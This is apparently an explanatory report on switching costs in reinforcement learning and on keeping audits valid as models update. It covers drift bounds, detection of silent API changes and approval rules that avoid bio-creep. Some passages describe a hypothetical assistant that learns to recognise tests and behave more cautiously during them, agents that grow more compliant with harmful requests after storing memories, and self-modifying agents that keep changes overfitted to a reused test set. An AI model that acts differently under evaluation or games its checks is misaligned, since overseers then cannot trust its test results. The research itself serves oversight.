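- $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant times", and $\tilde O(\cdot)$ also leaves out logarithmic factors.
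- $\Omega(\cdot)$ means "at least a constant times".

Bai and colleagues' agent keeps two estimates of the value of each action in each state at each step. It updates the first with every new observation and uses the second to act. The second stays fixed until the agent copies the first over it. If an episode has $H$ steps, the agent copies after each of roughly the first $10H^2$ times it takes an action in a given state and step. After that, it copies only when the count has grown by a factor of $1+\eta$, with $\eta = 1/(2H(H+1))$. With five steps, it copies after each of roughly the first 250 times and then whenever the count has grown by a sixtieth, which is much more often than copying each time the count doubles. Frequent copying is necessary because an error at one step carries over into the estimates for all earlier steps.

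This agent has a regret of $\tilde O(\sqrt{H^4SAT})$ and a local switching cost, the number of table entries changed, of $O(H^3SA\log(K/A))$. A refined version lowers the regret by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ if the run is long enough. Bai and colleagues also prove that any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than $T$ must have a local switching cost of $\Omega(HSA)$, because the agent has to try each action in each state at each step, which requires changing entries.

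Qiao and colleagues extended the faster schedule to these problems. There are $A^{HS}$ possible policies, too many to treat each one as an option in a bandit problem. Three kinds of reader, three stories and five steps already give more than 14 million. Their algorithm learns about all the policies at once by learning how the environment behaves. In each stage, it visits every combination of step, state and action that it can reach, estimates how likely each state is to come next, and then discards the policies that would clearly earn less reward than the best one. It sets aside states that no remaining policy reaches often enough to matter. The stage lengths grow as in the bandit schedule, and the operator can fix them before the run.

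The resulting regret is $\tilde O(\sqrt{H^4S^2AT})$, with $O(HSA\log\log T)$ policy changes. Qiao and colleagues prove two matching lower bounds on the global switching cost, which is the number of policy changes. Any algorithm with $\tilde O(\sqrt{T})$ regret needs $\Omega(HSA\log\log T)$ changes, and any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than $T$ needs $\Omega(HSA)$. Their simpler method, which explores first and then settles on one policy, uses $O(HSA)$ changes, but its regret grows as $T^{2/3}$.

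The next table uses the small news site's numbers: three states, three actions, and 200,000 episodes of five steps each, for a total of a million interactions. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors in the regret, so only the rough proportions are meaningful.

| Method | Order of changes | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 12,500 table entries | 75,000 |
| Qiao and colleagues, staged elimination | 120 policies | 130,000 |
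| Qiao and colleagues, explore first | 45 policies | 260,000 |

An agent could earn a total reward of at most a million in this run. Changing policy less often lowers the guaranteed reward here, though not necessarily the actual reward. Qiao and colleagues' staged algorithm is also hard to run on large problems, because it works through a list of every policy it has not yet discarded.

For problems with many states, researchers combine the linear model with episodes. The agent in *A Provably Efficient Algorithm for Linear Markov Decision Process* changes its policy when its information about some combination of features has doubled since the last change. It makes $O(dH\log K)$ changes, and any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than $K$ must make $\Omega(dH/\log d)$.

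Wang and colleagues use the determinant rule and find that about $dH\log T$ changes are enough if the agent chooses when to make them, compared with $\sqrt{T/(dH)}$ if it follows a fixed schedule. The first figure is smaller only in long runs. With five features and five steps, ignoring constants, a run must exceed about 3.6 million interactions. With 50 features, the regret bound for a million interactions is larger than the total reward available, so it gives no guarantee about performance.

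### Five deployments instead of half a million

These theorems don't cover neural networks, so researchers have had to find out by experiment how few policy changes agents that use them need. In 2020, soft actor-critic, a standard method for training simulated robots, changed its policy after every observation and made 100,000 to 500,000 changes while learning a task. The algorithm of Matsushima and colleagues used five to ten deployments.

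One agent collects 100,000 or 200,000 observations with one policy and uses them to train several models that predict the robot's next state. It then practises in these models instead of the environment. A policy that strays far from the data can exploit mistakes in the models, so each new policy starts as an imitation of the deployed one and moves away from it in small steps. Other methods limited to the same few deployments often made hardly any progress.

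The new method needed fewer deployments but more data. Matsushima and colleagues acknowledge that soft actor-critic, with no limit on its updates, learned from far fewer observations. Xu and colleagues add that the new method's final rewards remained substantially lower in many cases, even after ten times as much data. An operator who can collect data cheaply but finds each release expensive may accept this tradeoff, though one whose data come from patients probably would not.

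Such experiments might suggest that the number of deployments can stay constant however long the episodes become. The lower bound of about $H$ deployments that Huang and colleagues proved for mixtures of policies rules this out. In full, an agent that collects $N$ episodes per deployment needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of

$$\frac{H}{\lceil \log_d(NH) \rceil}$$

deployments, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 steps, 50 features and a million episodes per deployment, that is about 20.

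An agent may need several deployments because it can't study the late steps of an episode until it can reach them. If readers leave a site after two poor suggestions, the site gathers almost no data on the fifth suggestion. It has to learn to make good early suggestions and deploy that policy before it can start learning about later ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a patient who refuses further treatment when the first stage fails. Increasing $N$, the amount of data per deployment, helps only a little because $N$ appears inside a logarithm.

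### The rules in a benchmark

Xu and colleagues tested whether the rules from the theorems work for agents with neural networks. Using the two-copy arrangement described earlier, they compared five rules for when to deploy the newly trained copy:

- *Fixed interval*: deploy every 1,000 steps.
- *Visit count*: deploy when the number of times the agent has taken an action in a state reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.
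- *Information matrix*: deploy when the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix has doubled. This replaces the determinant, which they could not compute accurately enough.
- *Actions*: deploy when the two copies choose different actions in a large enough share of recent states.
- *Features*: deploy when the two networks' internal representations of recent states have become different enough.

The tests covered a simulator of sepsis treatment, 56 Atari video games and six simulated robots. A rule scored zero on a task if the agent using it earned a reward more than 20% below that of an agent with unlimited changes. Otherwise its score was the natural logarithm of the factor by which it reduced changes, so a score of 6.91 means a thousand times fewer policy changes.

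| Rule | Sepsis | Atari | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 9.63 | 3.61 | 8.20 |
| Fixed interval | 6.91 | 3.15 | 6.91 |
| Information matrix | 8.88 | 2.11 | 4.83 |
| Actions | 4.16 | 2.82 | 3.45 |
| Visit count | 0.0 | 1.81 | 1.92 |

The fixed interval beat both theory-based rules on the games and the robots, even though nobody had tuned it to the task. *Beyond Information Gain* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the study, concludes that the theory-based rules recover the best rewards but often change the policy far more than the alternatives. The visit count did worst. In the sepsis simulator, it changed the policy almost as often as an agent with no limit, probably because a patient described by 46 clinical measurements is hardly ever in the same state twice. Nearly every observation is therefore a first visit, which triggers a change.

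The advantage of comparing features is less certain than it appears in the table, because Xu and colleagues searched for the threshold that saved the most changes without hurting the reward but kept the fixed interval at 1,000 steps. The sepsis results are weak evidence about learning, since a policy that chose treatments at random averaged 13 points out of a possible 15. A thousandfold reduction can also still leave many versions. The Atari agents trained for three million steps, so even the fixed interval produced about 3,000 policies per game.

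The fixed interval is still a good option for an operator who has to arrange reviews. It gives reviewers a predictable timetable, and in these tests it kept most of the benefit of more sophisticated rules.

### What the theorems leave out

The theorems don't limit the size of a policy change. Bai and colleagues note that an algorithm can keep its global count low by replacing the policy "entirely" each time. The five-stage schedule can also end with a large change. If the two stories are still too close to separate at visit 421,700, Perchet and colleagues' algorithm picks the one with the higher average and shows it to everybody. That changes what about half of the readers see, and the new policy then applies to 58% of all visits.

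Matsushima and colleagues come closer to limiting the size of each policy change. They prove that in an idealised version of their algorithm, a new policy can move only a limited distance from the one that collected the data. This limit is meant to keep the agent where its models are accurate, but a reviewer could use such a limit too.

Limiting policy changes also does not make exploration safe. Regret adds up losses over the whole run, so the total can be low even when a few people are seriously harmed. In Perchet and colleagues' trial design, half of the patients in each exploratory batch receive the worse treatment until a statistical test can tell the two apart. Qiao and colleagues' algorithm is designed to try every action in every state it can reach, including any that a doctor would rule out. Huang and colleagues treat safety as a separate extension of their problem, with its own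 constraints, which would be unnecessary if a small number of deployments already ensured safety.

Long stages can prolong the harm from a faulty policy. If the policy introduced at visit 421,700 offends some readers without reducing clicks, the schedule leaves it in place for another 578,300 visits. An agent that updated constantly might not detect the problem either, since the reward doesn't reflect it, but its next update could remove the behaviour by chance. A site with few scheduled changes therefore needs a way to withdraw a policy between them.

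The timing of the changes is also a problem for reviewers. If a million visits are spread evenly over ninety days, 14 of the 20 changes under the doubling schedule fall on the first day, and an editor who needs a working day per version could review only one of them. Under the determinant rule, the dates are harder to predict because they depend on which readers visit. If approval takes so long that the data double again, the agent is using only a quarter of the data it has collected, and its error may be twice what it would be with all of them.

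An operator can avoid the early rush by making the first stage longer. If it lasts a full day instead of two hours, the possible loss rises from 1,000 clicks to about 11,000. That assumes the worst case, in which every reader would click one story and none would click the other. The loss for the whole day is about 280 clicks if the click rates are five percentage points apart and half of the readers see each story.

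## Whether test results still describe the agent in use

Auditors need time to test an agent, and its policy may change before they report. The auditability argument for limiting policy changes has three premises: test results describe the version tested, a policy change can alter the property tested, and retesting takes time and money. If all three hold, the more often the policy changes, the more of the time people use the agent without valid evidence about it.

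### How long a result stays true

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but people often rely on a test result long after the tested version is gone. In New York City, for example, a bias audit of a hiring tool counts as evidence for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how well such a result would hold up for language models. The models decided whether and how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year after the first audit in September 2025, the providers had retired two of the four models and withdrawn a third from the route Facchini had used to access it. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size.

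Every model, including the successors of the retired models, gave more money to elite graduates in every round of tests, though by different amounts. An auditor's finding about the direction of the bias would still have been correct a year later, but an estimate of its size would not.

The second premise therefore holds for some properties and not for others. Suppose software outside the news site's policy blocks any story the editors have not supplied. A test showing that readers never see such a story then stays valid however the policy changes. But after one night's training, the policy may no longer show young and old readers election news equally often, even if it did when tested.

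A developer's description of an update does not reliably show which earlier test results still apply. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) gave language models narrow updates, such as extra medical training or a new rule, and compared their decisions before and after, mostly on multiple-choice questions. For updates made with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, only about 7–36% of the changed decisions fell within the intended subject or rule. One medical update changed 9.9% of decisions outside medicine, but an auditor who checked only the average score there would have seen accuracy rise by 1.1 percentage points.

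### How much use the evidence covers

Suppose testing starts when a version is released and takes $L$ days, and the policy changes every $C$ days. Nobody has a result for the first $L$ days of each version, so

$$\text{share of use covered} \le \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{L}{C}\right)$$

This is an upper limit because tests can also miss faults. It assumes steady traffic, and that every change makes the old result invalid. If testing takes ten days:

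| Update interval | Share of use covered, at most |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 89% |
| 30 days | 67% |
| 14 days | 29% |
| 10 days | 0 |
| 5 hours | 0 |

If a new version comes out every five hours, the report arrives 48 versions late. To cover 89% of use at that pace, the tests would have to finish in 33 minutes. An automated set of test questions might finish that quickly, but a team of experts looking for ways to misuse the agent could not. The third premise is therefore much stronger for some kinds of test than for others.

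When versions last for different lengths of time, the number of days without evidence is

$$\sum_i \min(d_i, L)$$

where $d_i$ is the number of days that version $i$ is in use. The five-stage learning schedule described earlier does fairly well by this measure. In the ninety-day example, only its last three versions outlast a ten-day test, but the tests still cover 57 of the 90 days. Five versions of equal length would have only 40 days covered. The early versions of the growing schedule get no coverage at all, however, and they are the ones that have learned least.

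The operator can avoid this gap by testing each version before release, but this delays every policy by ten days. If training takes no time, the newest data behind a quarterly policy are on average 45 days old while it is in use. Ten days of testing raise that to 55 days, a modest loss. For a policy retrained nightly, the average age rises from half a day to ten and a half days. A news agent would then choose today's stories based on what readers clicked a week and a half ago, and most of the benefit of nightly training would be lost.

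To keep releasing nightly, the site would also have to test ten versions at once. With only one team of testers, it could release a new version at most once every ten days. Corrections would have to wait too, unless the operator skipped the tests or went back to an older version.

### Finding the change that caused a fault

Suppose the news site discovers that its agent has been hiding health stories from older readers for 14 days. If the policy changes quarterly, one version was in use during that time, or two if a change fell within it, compared with about 67 if the policy changes every five hours.

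An engineer can search the 67 versions for the first faulty one only if the operator has kept them all. The engineer tests the middle version, discards the half of the list that cannot contain the first faulty one, and repeats, which takes about seven tests. If the fault is rare, each test may need many requests. For a fault that affects 0.8% of requests at random, an engineer needs about 373 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Seven such tests need about 2,600 requests, which a computer can send in minutes.

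Having fewer versions makes it easier to identify which release caused a fault, but not necessarily why. With frequent updates, the engineer has only five hours of training data to examine once she finds the faulty version, whereas a faulty quarterly version could have picked up the behaviour at any point in three months of data.

The search works less well when several changes overlap. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes such a case from August and September 2025. The faults were in the software that runs Anthropic's Claude language models, so the case is about tracing faults to their causes rather than online learning. On August 5, an error began sending 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. Two more bugs followed on August 25 and 26. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the first error much more common,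 and in the worst hour that error affected 16% of the model's requests.

Users on different platforms saw different symptoms, and some saw none. Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline that users reported, and its staff had no clear way to connect the complaints to particular changes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations the engineers could read.

A similar problem arose in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes affected different groups of users at different times, and together they looked like one general decline. One change was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away, but a bug deleted it again at every later turn. Human and automated reviews missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic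 took more than a week to find the cause.

Another change was an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding any harm, but removed it after broader tests showed a 3% drop. A version can therefore count as covered in the formula above and still have a fault.

Only three changes caused this confusion, so the overlap between changes seems to matter at least as much as their number. Anthropic's remedies include testing every change to the instructions separately, watching riskier changes for a while before going further, and releasing them gradually, which also leaves some users on the old version for comparison.

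To make a search possible, the operator needs to record when each interaction happened and which version handled it, and to keep the input where privacy rules allow. The operator also needs a complete working copy of each version, not just its weights, and a record of the data used to train it. If each user's agent has its own memory, an engineer may need a copy of that memory from the day of the fault.

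### Changes that nobody announces

The arithmetic so far assumes that the auditor knows when the policy changed. The many organisations that use a language model running on a provider's computers may not know. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents and services of nine providers. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one tested. DeepSeek kept the model name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

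Companies can make it possible to check whether a model has changed. Replicate, which hosts models, identifies each one by a code computed from its contents, so any change to the model produces a different code. An auditor who records the code can later check that the model is identical. Abraham and Bucknall found no other company in their sample that offered this.

Advance notice is also limited. Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring a model, and that they can edit the documents containing these promises at any time. In both cases Facchini could check, the provider gave less notice than it promised.

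Outsiders can, however, detect many changes for themselves. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages from two periods:

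$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods, and $n$ is the number of tokens observed. The method shuffles the samples between the periods many times and recalculates $S$ each time to judge whether the original $S$ is larger than chance would produce.

In laboratory tests, the method could detect a change as small as one step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per model, compared with $146 for an earlier method that compares longer answers. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 live services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, using a stricter rule to avoid false alarms. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these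 said it made changes regularly.

Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such models, return these probabilities. A later method needs only the model's ordinary output. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for inputs where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely output, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the same token appears every time. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. One provider's public log confirmed one of these changes, a redirect of requests from one Mistral model to another.

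With either method, an auditor can detect that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. New hardware can trigger the same alarm as new weights. A provider could also recognise the monitoring requests and return the old answers. The methods are therefore best used as a cheap way to decide when to run a fuller test.

### Retesting when behaviour has moved far enough

If most changes are harmless, retesting after every one wastes effort. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) suggests *drift bounds* instead. The deployed model would have to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and if it moved too far, that would automatically trigger a new evaluation.

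The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change as it works with users. It might become better at exploiting software flaws because security researchers use it. It might refuse less often because most users who object to a refusal have good reasons for their request. It might also learn to recognise tests and be more cautious during them. In each case, the original evaluation would no longer describe the assistant people are using.

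These are thought experiments, but the second is more plausible given Zhao and colleagues' finding that agents carried out more harmful requests after storing memories of harmless tasks. The essay sets memory aside because an operator can delete a harmful document but cannot reliably remove something from the weights. That is a good point about repair, but an evaluation can go out of date whether the change is in the agent's memory or its weights.

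The essay also proposes detailed logs of what the model learned, separation of the parts that keep it safe from the parts that learn, and continuous certification by regulators. It says none of its proposals is fully developed.

A drift bound needs a definition of distance, and Usama and Qadir provide one. Before training, the developer declares a region $E$ of inputs where behaviour is supposed to change. Any changed decision outside it counts as *leakage*:

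$$\lambda(E) = P\big(d_{f_1}(x) \ne d_{f_0}(x) \,\big|\, x \notin E\big)$$

where $d_{f_0}(x)$ and $d_{f_1}(x)$ are the old and new models' decisions on input $x$. The operator runs both models on the same traffic and counts the differences, so nobody has to know the right answers. If the first 158 inputs outside the region show no difference, the method certifies that leakage is at most 5%, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly certifying an update that leaks more. This guarantee holds even if the operator looks at the results continuously and stops as soon as they are good enough.

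Ordinary updates changed too many decisions to pass. When the researchers added training that kept the new model's decisions close to the old one's, updates passed after a few hundred to a few thousand test inputs. Retesting decisions of this kind can therefore be fast and need few inputs, which weakens the third premise. This retesting does not work for open-ended conversation. Grouping requests differently on the server changed the substance of 11–21% of answers even when the model was unchanged, and no update received a certificate.

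The number of updates still matters, because the bounds add up. Four updates, each with at most 5% leakage, could change decisions on up to 20% of traffic outside all the declared regions. After twenty nightly updates, the total reaches 100%, so the bounds no longer guarantee anything. This is another reason to compare each new version directly with the last one that auditors tested in full.

Even a small average distance can hide a serious change. If one request in a thousand is harmful, an agent could stop refusing all of them while changing only 0.1% of its decisions. A drift bound meant for safety therefore needs a separate measure of refusals on harmful requests. Abraham and Bucknall propose a separate check of this kind, which would trigger a full re-evaluation if refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests. They warn that providers could tune their models to those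 tests while behaviour drifts elsewhere.

A stronger approach is to find a set of updates that all preserve the tested property. Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, compute a region of weight settings in which every model provably meets a given specification. If an update would take the weights outside the region, the method moves them back inside. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies an auditor who knows the owner will change the model after the audit, and who looks for the permitted models that would keep the audited property.

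As long as the agent stays within such a set, the old evidence remains valid however often the policy changes. In the coverage formula, $C$ would then be the time between changes that take the agent outside the set. But this requires stating the property precisely enough to prove things about it, which is much easier for a limit on error rates than for "gives no useful help to criminals".

### Testing how the agent learns

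Pacchiardi and colleagues reject the assumption that an evaluation has to describe one version of an agent. Testing after every step can still work for a system that learns well-defined tasks, which might include choosing news stories, but they consider it infeasible for general-purpose agents. For those agents, they want evaluators to study *trajectories*, the paths an agent's behaviour takes as it gains experience.

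Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the agent through long series of interactions in a *sandbox*, a controlled test environment. Some copies would follow a script, others would deal with simulated users who react to the agent, and others would choose their own next task. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning and test each copy's abilities and tendencies. Switching off learning also makes it less likely that the agent learns to pass the tests, a risk that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raises.

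The results would show which kinds of behaviour the agent can develop and how likely each is. They would also provide training data for a *predictive monitor*, a program that forecasts the agent's later behaviour from its present state and expected interactions. Operators could then step in before a deployed copy became unsafe.

If testing the learning process worked, it would undermine the auditability argument. The results would still apply after a policy change that followed a tested path, even if the agent changed its policy every five hours or after every conversation.

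So far this is a proposal, and Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles that could defeat it. One is sensitivity to small differences. Two copies that start out almost identical may end up behaving very differently, as two nearly identical states of the atmosphere can lead to different weather. In such systems, a small initial difference $\delta_0$ grows roughly as

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

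where $\lambda$ is now the rate of growth. If the difference doubled every hundred conversations, measuring the agent's state a thousand times more precisely would extend a reliable forecast by only about a thousand conversations.

The other obstacle is that learning may settle into any one of several stable outcomes, which mathematicians call *attractors*. A memory of mostly cautious examples may lead the agent to act cautiously and store more of them, while a slightly different initial memory may lead it to take more risks and store examples of those instead. If every sandbox run begins in similar conditions, evaluators may see only one outcome.

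More runs give stronger evidence, but the assurance is still limited. If 300 independent runs all end well, the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of such runs end badly. With 10,000 separate copies in use, about 100 could still end badly. The 1% limit also applies only to experiences like those in the sandbox, and an attacker can deliberately look for others.

Nobody yet knows how common either obstacle is in real agents. Pacchiardi and colleagues call both plausible and want evaluators to look for them in today's systems. Evaluators could prove sensitivity by finding one pair of copies that diverge, or prove that another stable outcome exists by finding one run that settles somewhere new. To rule out either obstacle, they would need to know something about every state the agent could reach.

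Designers could also make an agent's learning easier to predict. Some update rules make small differences shrink instead of grow. A designer could also stop an agent from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts are reliable, or have it pause or reverse its learning when a monitor can no longer track it. Such an agent could still change its policy often, but it could learn only a limited amount before somebody had to check it again.

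## How errors build up over repeated approved updates

An agent can become unsafe over many updates even if each one is tested before release. Each test has some chance of passing a harmful update, so a long enough series will probably let one through. Small losses can also add up even when every test is accurate, because many approval rules allow an update to be slightly worse than the version it replaces.

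### One wrong pass in a long series

Operators usually set a test so that a harmful update has at most a 5% chance of passing. If they test 20 harmful updates and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{20} \approx 0.64$$

For 89 nightly updates, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 99%, and four or five harmful updates would pass on average. This problem, which statisticians call *multiplicity*, is less severe when most updates are good. If only five of the 20 updates are harmful, the chance of at least one wrong pass falls to 23%.

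The risk of approving a harmful update by chance depends on the number of tests rather than the number of releases. A site that tests a candidate every night and releases three in ninety days has made few policy changes, but harmful candidates have had up to 89 chances to pass.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the tests. To keep the total chance of a wrong pass below 5% over 20 updates, the operator allows each test 0.25%. This works even if the test results are not independent. But a stricter test rejects more good updates unless it has more data. To detect an improvement of a given size four times out of five, the operator needs about twice as much data as for a single test at 5%.

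These figures assume new test data for every update. Good test data are scarce in medicine because someone has to establish each patient's true diagnosis, so developers are tempted to reuse them. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) warn that a developer who sees earlier results can fit later updates to the quirks of that dataset. Under their methods, the developer learns only whether each update passed. Even then, the second proposal may depend on the first result and the third on the first two, so five rounds allow for 31 possible proposals (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16). A plain Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate among all 31, which leaves 0.16% for each test.

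To waste less of the permitted error, some procedures pass an approved update's share on to later tests. This is safe because the guarantee limits the chance of making even one wrong approval. If the update was good, approving it used none of the permitted error. If it was bad, a wrong approval has already happened, and further ones don't count against the guarantee.

Many agents that modify themselves face no such test and keep any change that raises their score on a small set of problems that they reuse each time. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) ran agents built on small language models this way, using 40 maths problems to judge each change to their instructions. No large improvement was available. The agents kept 13 to 21 changes per run, but a check on 120 fresh problems found that 72–100% of these brought no gain. The smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy, while the largest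 lost none.

ZayxShawn's alternative is a betting test. Both versions attempt the same problems, and the test counts only those that exactly one of them solves. The stake starts at 1, grows by half each time the new version wins, and shrinks by half each time it loses. If the new version is no better, the stake has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The operator can therefore check the stake after every problem and approve the change as soon as it reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. With this test, the agents kept fewer than one change per run. The 1-in-20 limit applies to each decision separately, so wrong approvals can still build up over a long run.

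### Losses that every test allows

A non-inferiority margin sets how much worse than its reference an update may be and still pass. Useful trade-offs require such a margin. For example, a program that looks for a disease in medical images has a *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients it flags, and a *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update that raises sensitivity by four percentage points and lowers specificity by one may well be worth having.

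Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied what such margins do over many updates, prompted by a proposal from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to let manufacturers update software under a procedure agreed in advance. Under their rule, a new version $f'$ is *acceptable* relative to an old version $f$ if

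$$m_k(f') \ge m_k(f) - \epsilon_k \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad m_k(f') > m_k(f) \ \text{ for at least one } k$$

where $m_k$ is the $k$-th measure of performance, such as sensitivity, and $\epsilon_k$ is its margin. An update may lose a little on some measures, but it has to gain on at least one.

Suppose the margin is five percentage points, and each update loses 2.5 points on one measure and gains 1.25 on the other, alternating between them:

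| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.00% | 80.00% |
| Update 1 | 77.50% | 81.25% |
| Update 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% |
| Update 3 | 76.25% | 80.00% |
| Update 4 | 77.50% | 77.50% |

Each update is acceptable compared with the one before it, but update 2 is already worse than the original on both measures. After 20 updates, both are at 67.5%. This gradual decline is called *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials, where it can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved.

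More data reduce the chance of wrongly passing an update but don't reduce bio-creep. All 20 of these updates would pass even a perfect test, because each one meets the rule. To reduce bio-creep, the operator has to change what the test compares.

### Which earlier versions to compare with

Comparing each update only with the first version stops the decline in the table at update 2, but it also allows later gains to disappear. *When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose success rate on a task rises from 0.30 to 0.90 and then falls to 0.26. With a margin of 0.05, the last version still passes because it is compared only with the first.

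Feng and colleagues therefore compare each candidate with every version approved so far. They define a *bad approval* as the approval of a version that is unacceptable relative to any of those earlier versions. Update 2 fails when compared with the original, and the robot's third version fails when compared with its second.

The additional comparisons don't require dividing the permitted error further. The rule tests the candidate against the oldest version first, moves on to the next only if the candidate passes, and stops at the first failure. A bad candidate is unacceptable relative to at least one earlier version. To be approved, it must wrongly pass the test against the oldest such version, and the chance of that is no more than the error permitted for one test. However, the operator has to keep every approved version able to run on new data.

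Ma and Wu propose a method that uses fewer resources by keeping one reference version for each task. An adopted update replaces a task's reference only if the test shows that it performs at least as well on that task. This lets the standard for each task rise and prevents it from falling unless the test is wrong. A real improvement that is too small for the test to confirm isn't protected from later updates.

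### An error budget

Comparing with all approved versions deals with bio-creep, but a rule that runs many tests still makes occasional errors. Feng and colleagues limit these with the *bad approval count*, the number of bad approvals to expect within a moving window of $W$ periods:

$$\text{BAC}_W(T) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{bad approvals from period } T-W \text{ to } T\big]$$

The chance of at least one bad approval in the window is never higher than this number.

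The rule starts with an error budget $\alpha$. When a candidate arrives, the rule allocates part of this budget as the permitted error for that candidate's tests, and returns it when those tests leave the window. With a budget of 20%, a window of 15 periods and one candidate per period, an even split permits an error of about 1.3% per candidate, compared with 5% under a simple rule.

The error budget refills over time, whether or not earlier approvals turned out well. Over 200 periods, the limit would therefore permit between two and three bad approvals on average. An infinite window would be stricter, but the budget would then never refill. If the permitted error shrank with the square of the number of tests, for instance, the hundredth test would be allowed only about 0.001%, and hardly any improvement would be large enough to pass, a problem statisticians call "alpha-death".

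Feng and colleagues also designed a rule that refills the budget when a version becomes a *benchmark*, meaning it is shown to be at least as good as the previous benchmark on every measure and better on one. Approval alone does not refill the budget, because a developer could then gain unlimited budget by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable relative to the other.

### Simulated developers

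Feng and colleagues tested the rules on simulated programs that sort patients into sick and healthy. They ran each simulation 50 times with a margin of 0.05. The rules that compared candidates with only the first or only the latest version used tests with a permitted error rate of 5%. The error-controlled rule compared candidates with all approved versions and had a budget of 0.2 for a window of 15 periods.

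The simulated developers behaved in four ways:

- *Slowly worsening*: over 200 periods, each proposal lost half the margin on one measure and gained a quarter of it on the other, as in the table of versions above.
- *Rising and falling*: over 100 periods, proposals improved for 15 periods and then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten.
- *Growing data*: over 40 periods, the developer retrained the same kind of model on more and more patients.
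- *Large gains*: over 20 periods, each proposal was four percentage points better than the deployed version on both measures.

The next table shows the average sensitivity at the end of the run, with the average number of versions in brackets. The version count includes the original, so 1 means no updates.

| Rule | Slowly worsening | Rising and falling | Growing data | Large gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
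| Never update | 0.788 (1) | 0.697 (1) | 0.574 (1) | 0.682 (1) |
| Compare with first | 0.779 (2.2) | 0.749 (43.4) | 0.958 (22.1) | 0.803 (17.2) |
| Compare with latest | 0.715 (9.9) | 0.801 (3.7) | 0.956 (4.5) | 0.802 (4.4) |
| Error-controlled | 0.778 (2.0) | 0.799 (2.9) | 0.952 (3.2) | 0.801 (4.0) |
| Approve everything | – | 0.711 (99) | 0.958 (39) | 0.803 (19) |

When proposed updates slowly got worse, comparing each one only with the latest approved version led to bio-creep. That rule approved 9.9 versions, and sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715. The error-controlled rule approved 2.0 versions and ended with a sensitivity of 0.778. But comparing only with the first version did just as well, so this simulation is better evidence for keeping an old reference than for using an error budget.

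When the proposals rose and fell in quality, never updating did worst, at 0.697. The error-controlled rule ended at 0.799 with 2.9 versions. Comparing each proposal with the first version ended at 0.749 with 43.4 versions, because once the proposals were far better than the original, they could decline for ten periods and still pass. Comparing with the latest version did best, at 0.801, because declining proposals in this simulation were worse on both measures, which this comparison detects. Neither comparison did well against both developers, but the error-controlled rule came close to the best result each time.

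With growing data or large gains, every rule that allowed updates ended at about the same level, and the rules differed mainly in how long they took to reach it. With growing data, sensitivity averaged over the whole run was 0.922 for approving everything and 0.825 for the error-controlled rule. With large gains, the averages were 0.790 and 0.753. Patients in the early periods get a worse program under the more cautious rule while evidence accumulates.

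### What strict approval costs

The simulations with a moving window allow some errors forever. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, study a budget for the agent's whole lifetime. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after it has formally proved the rewrite useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a test on fresh data. With a lifetime budget of $\delta$, the $k$-th test gets

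$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

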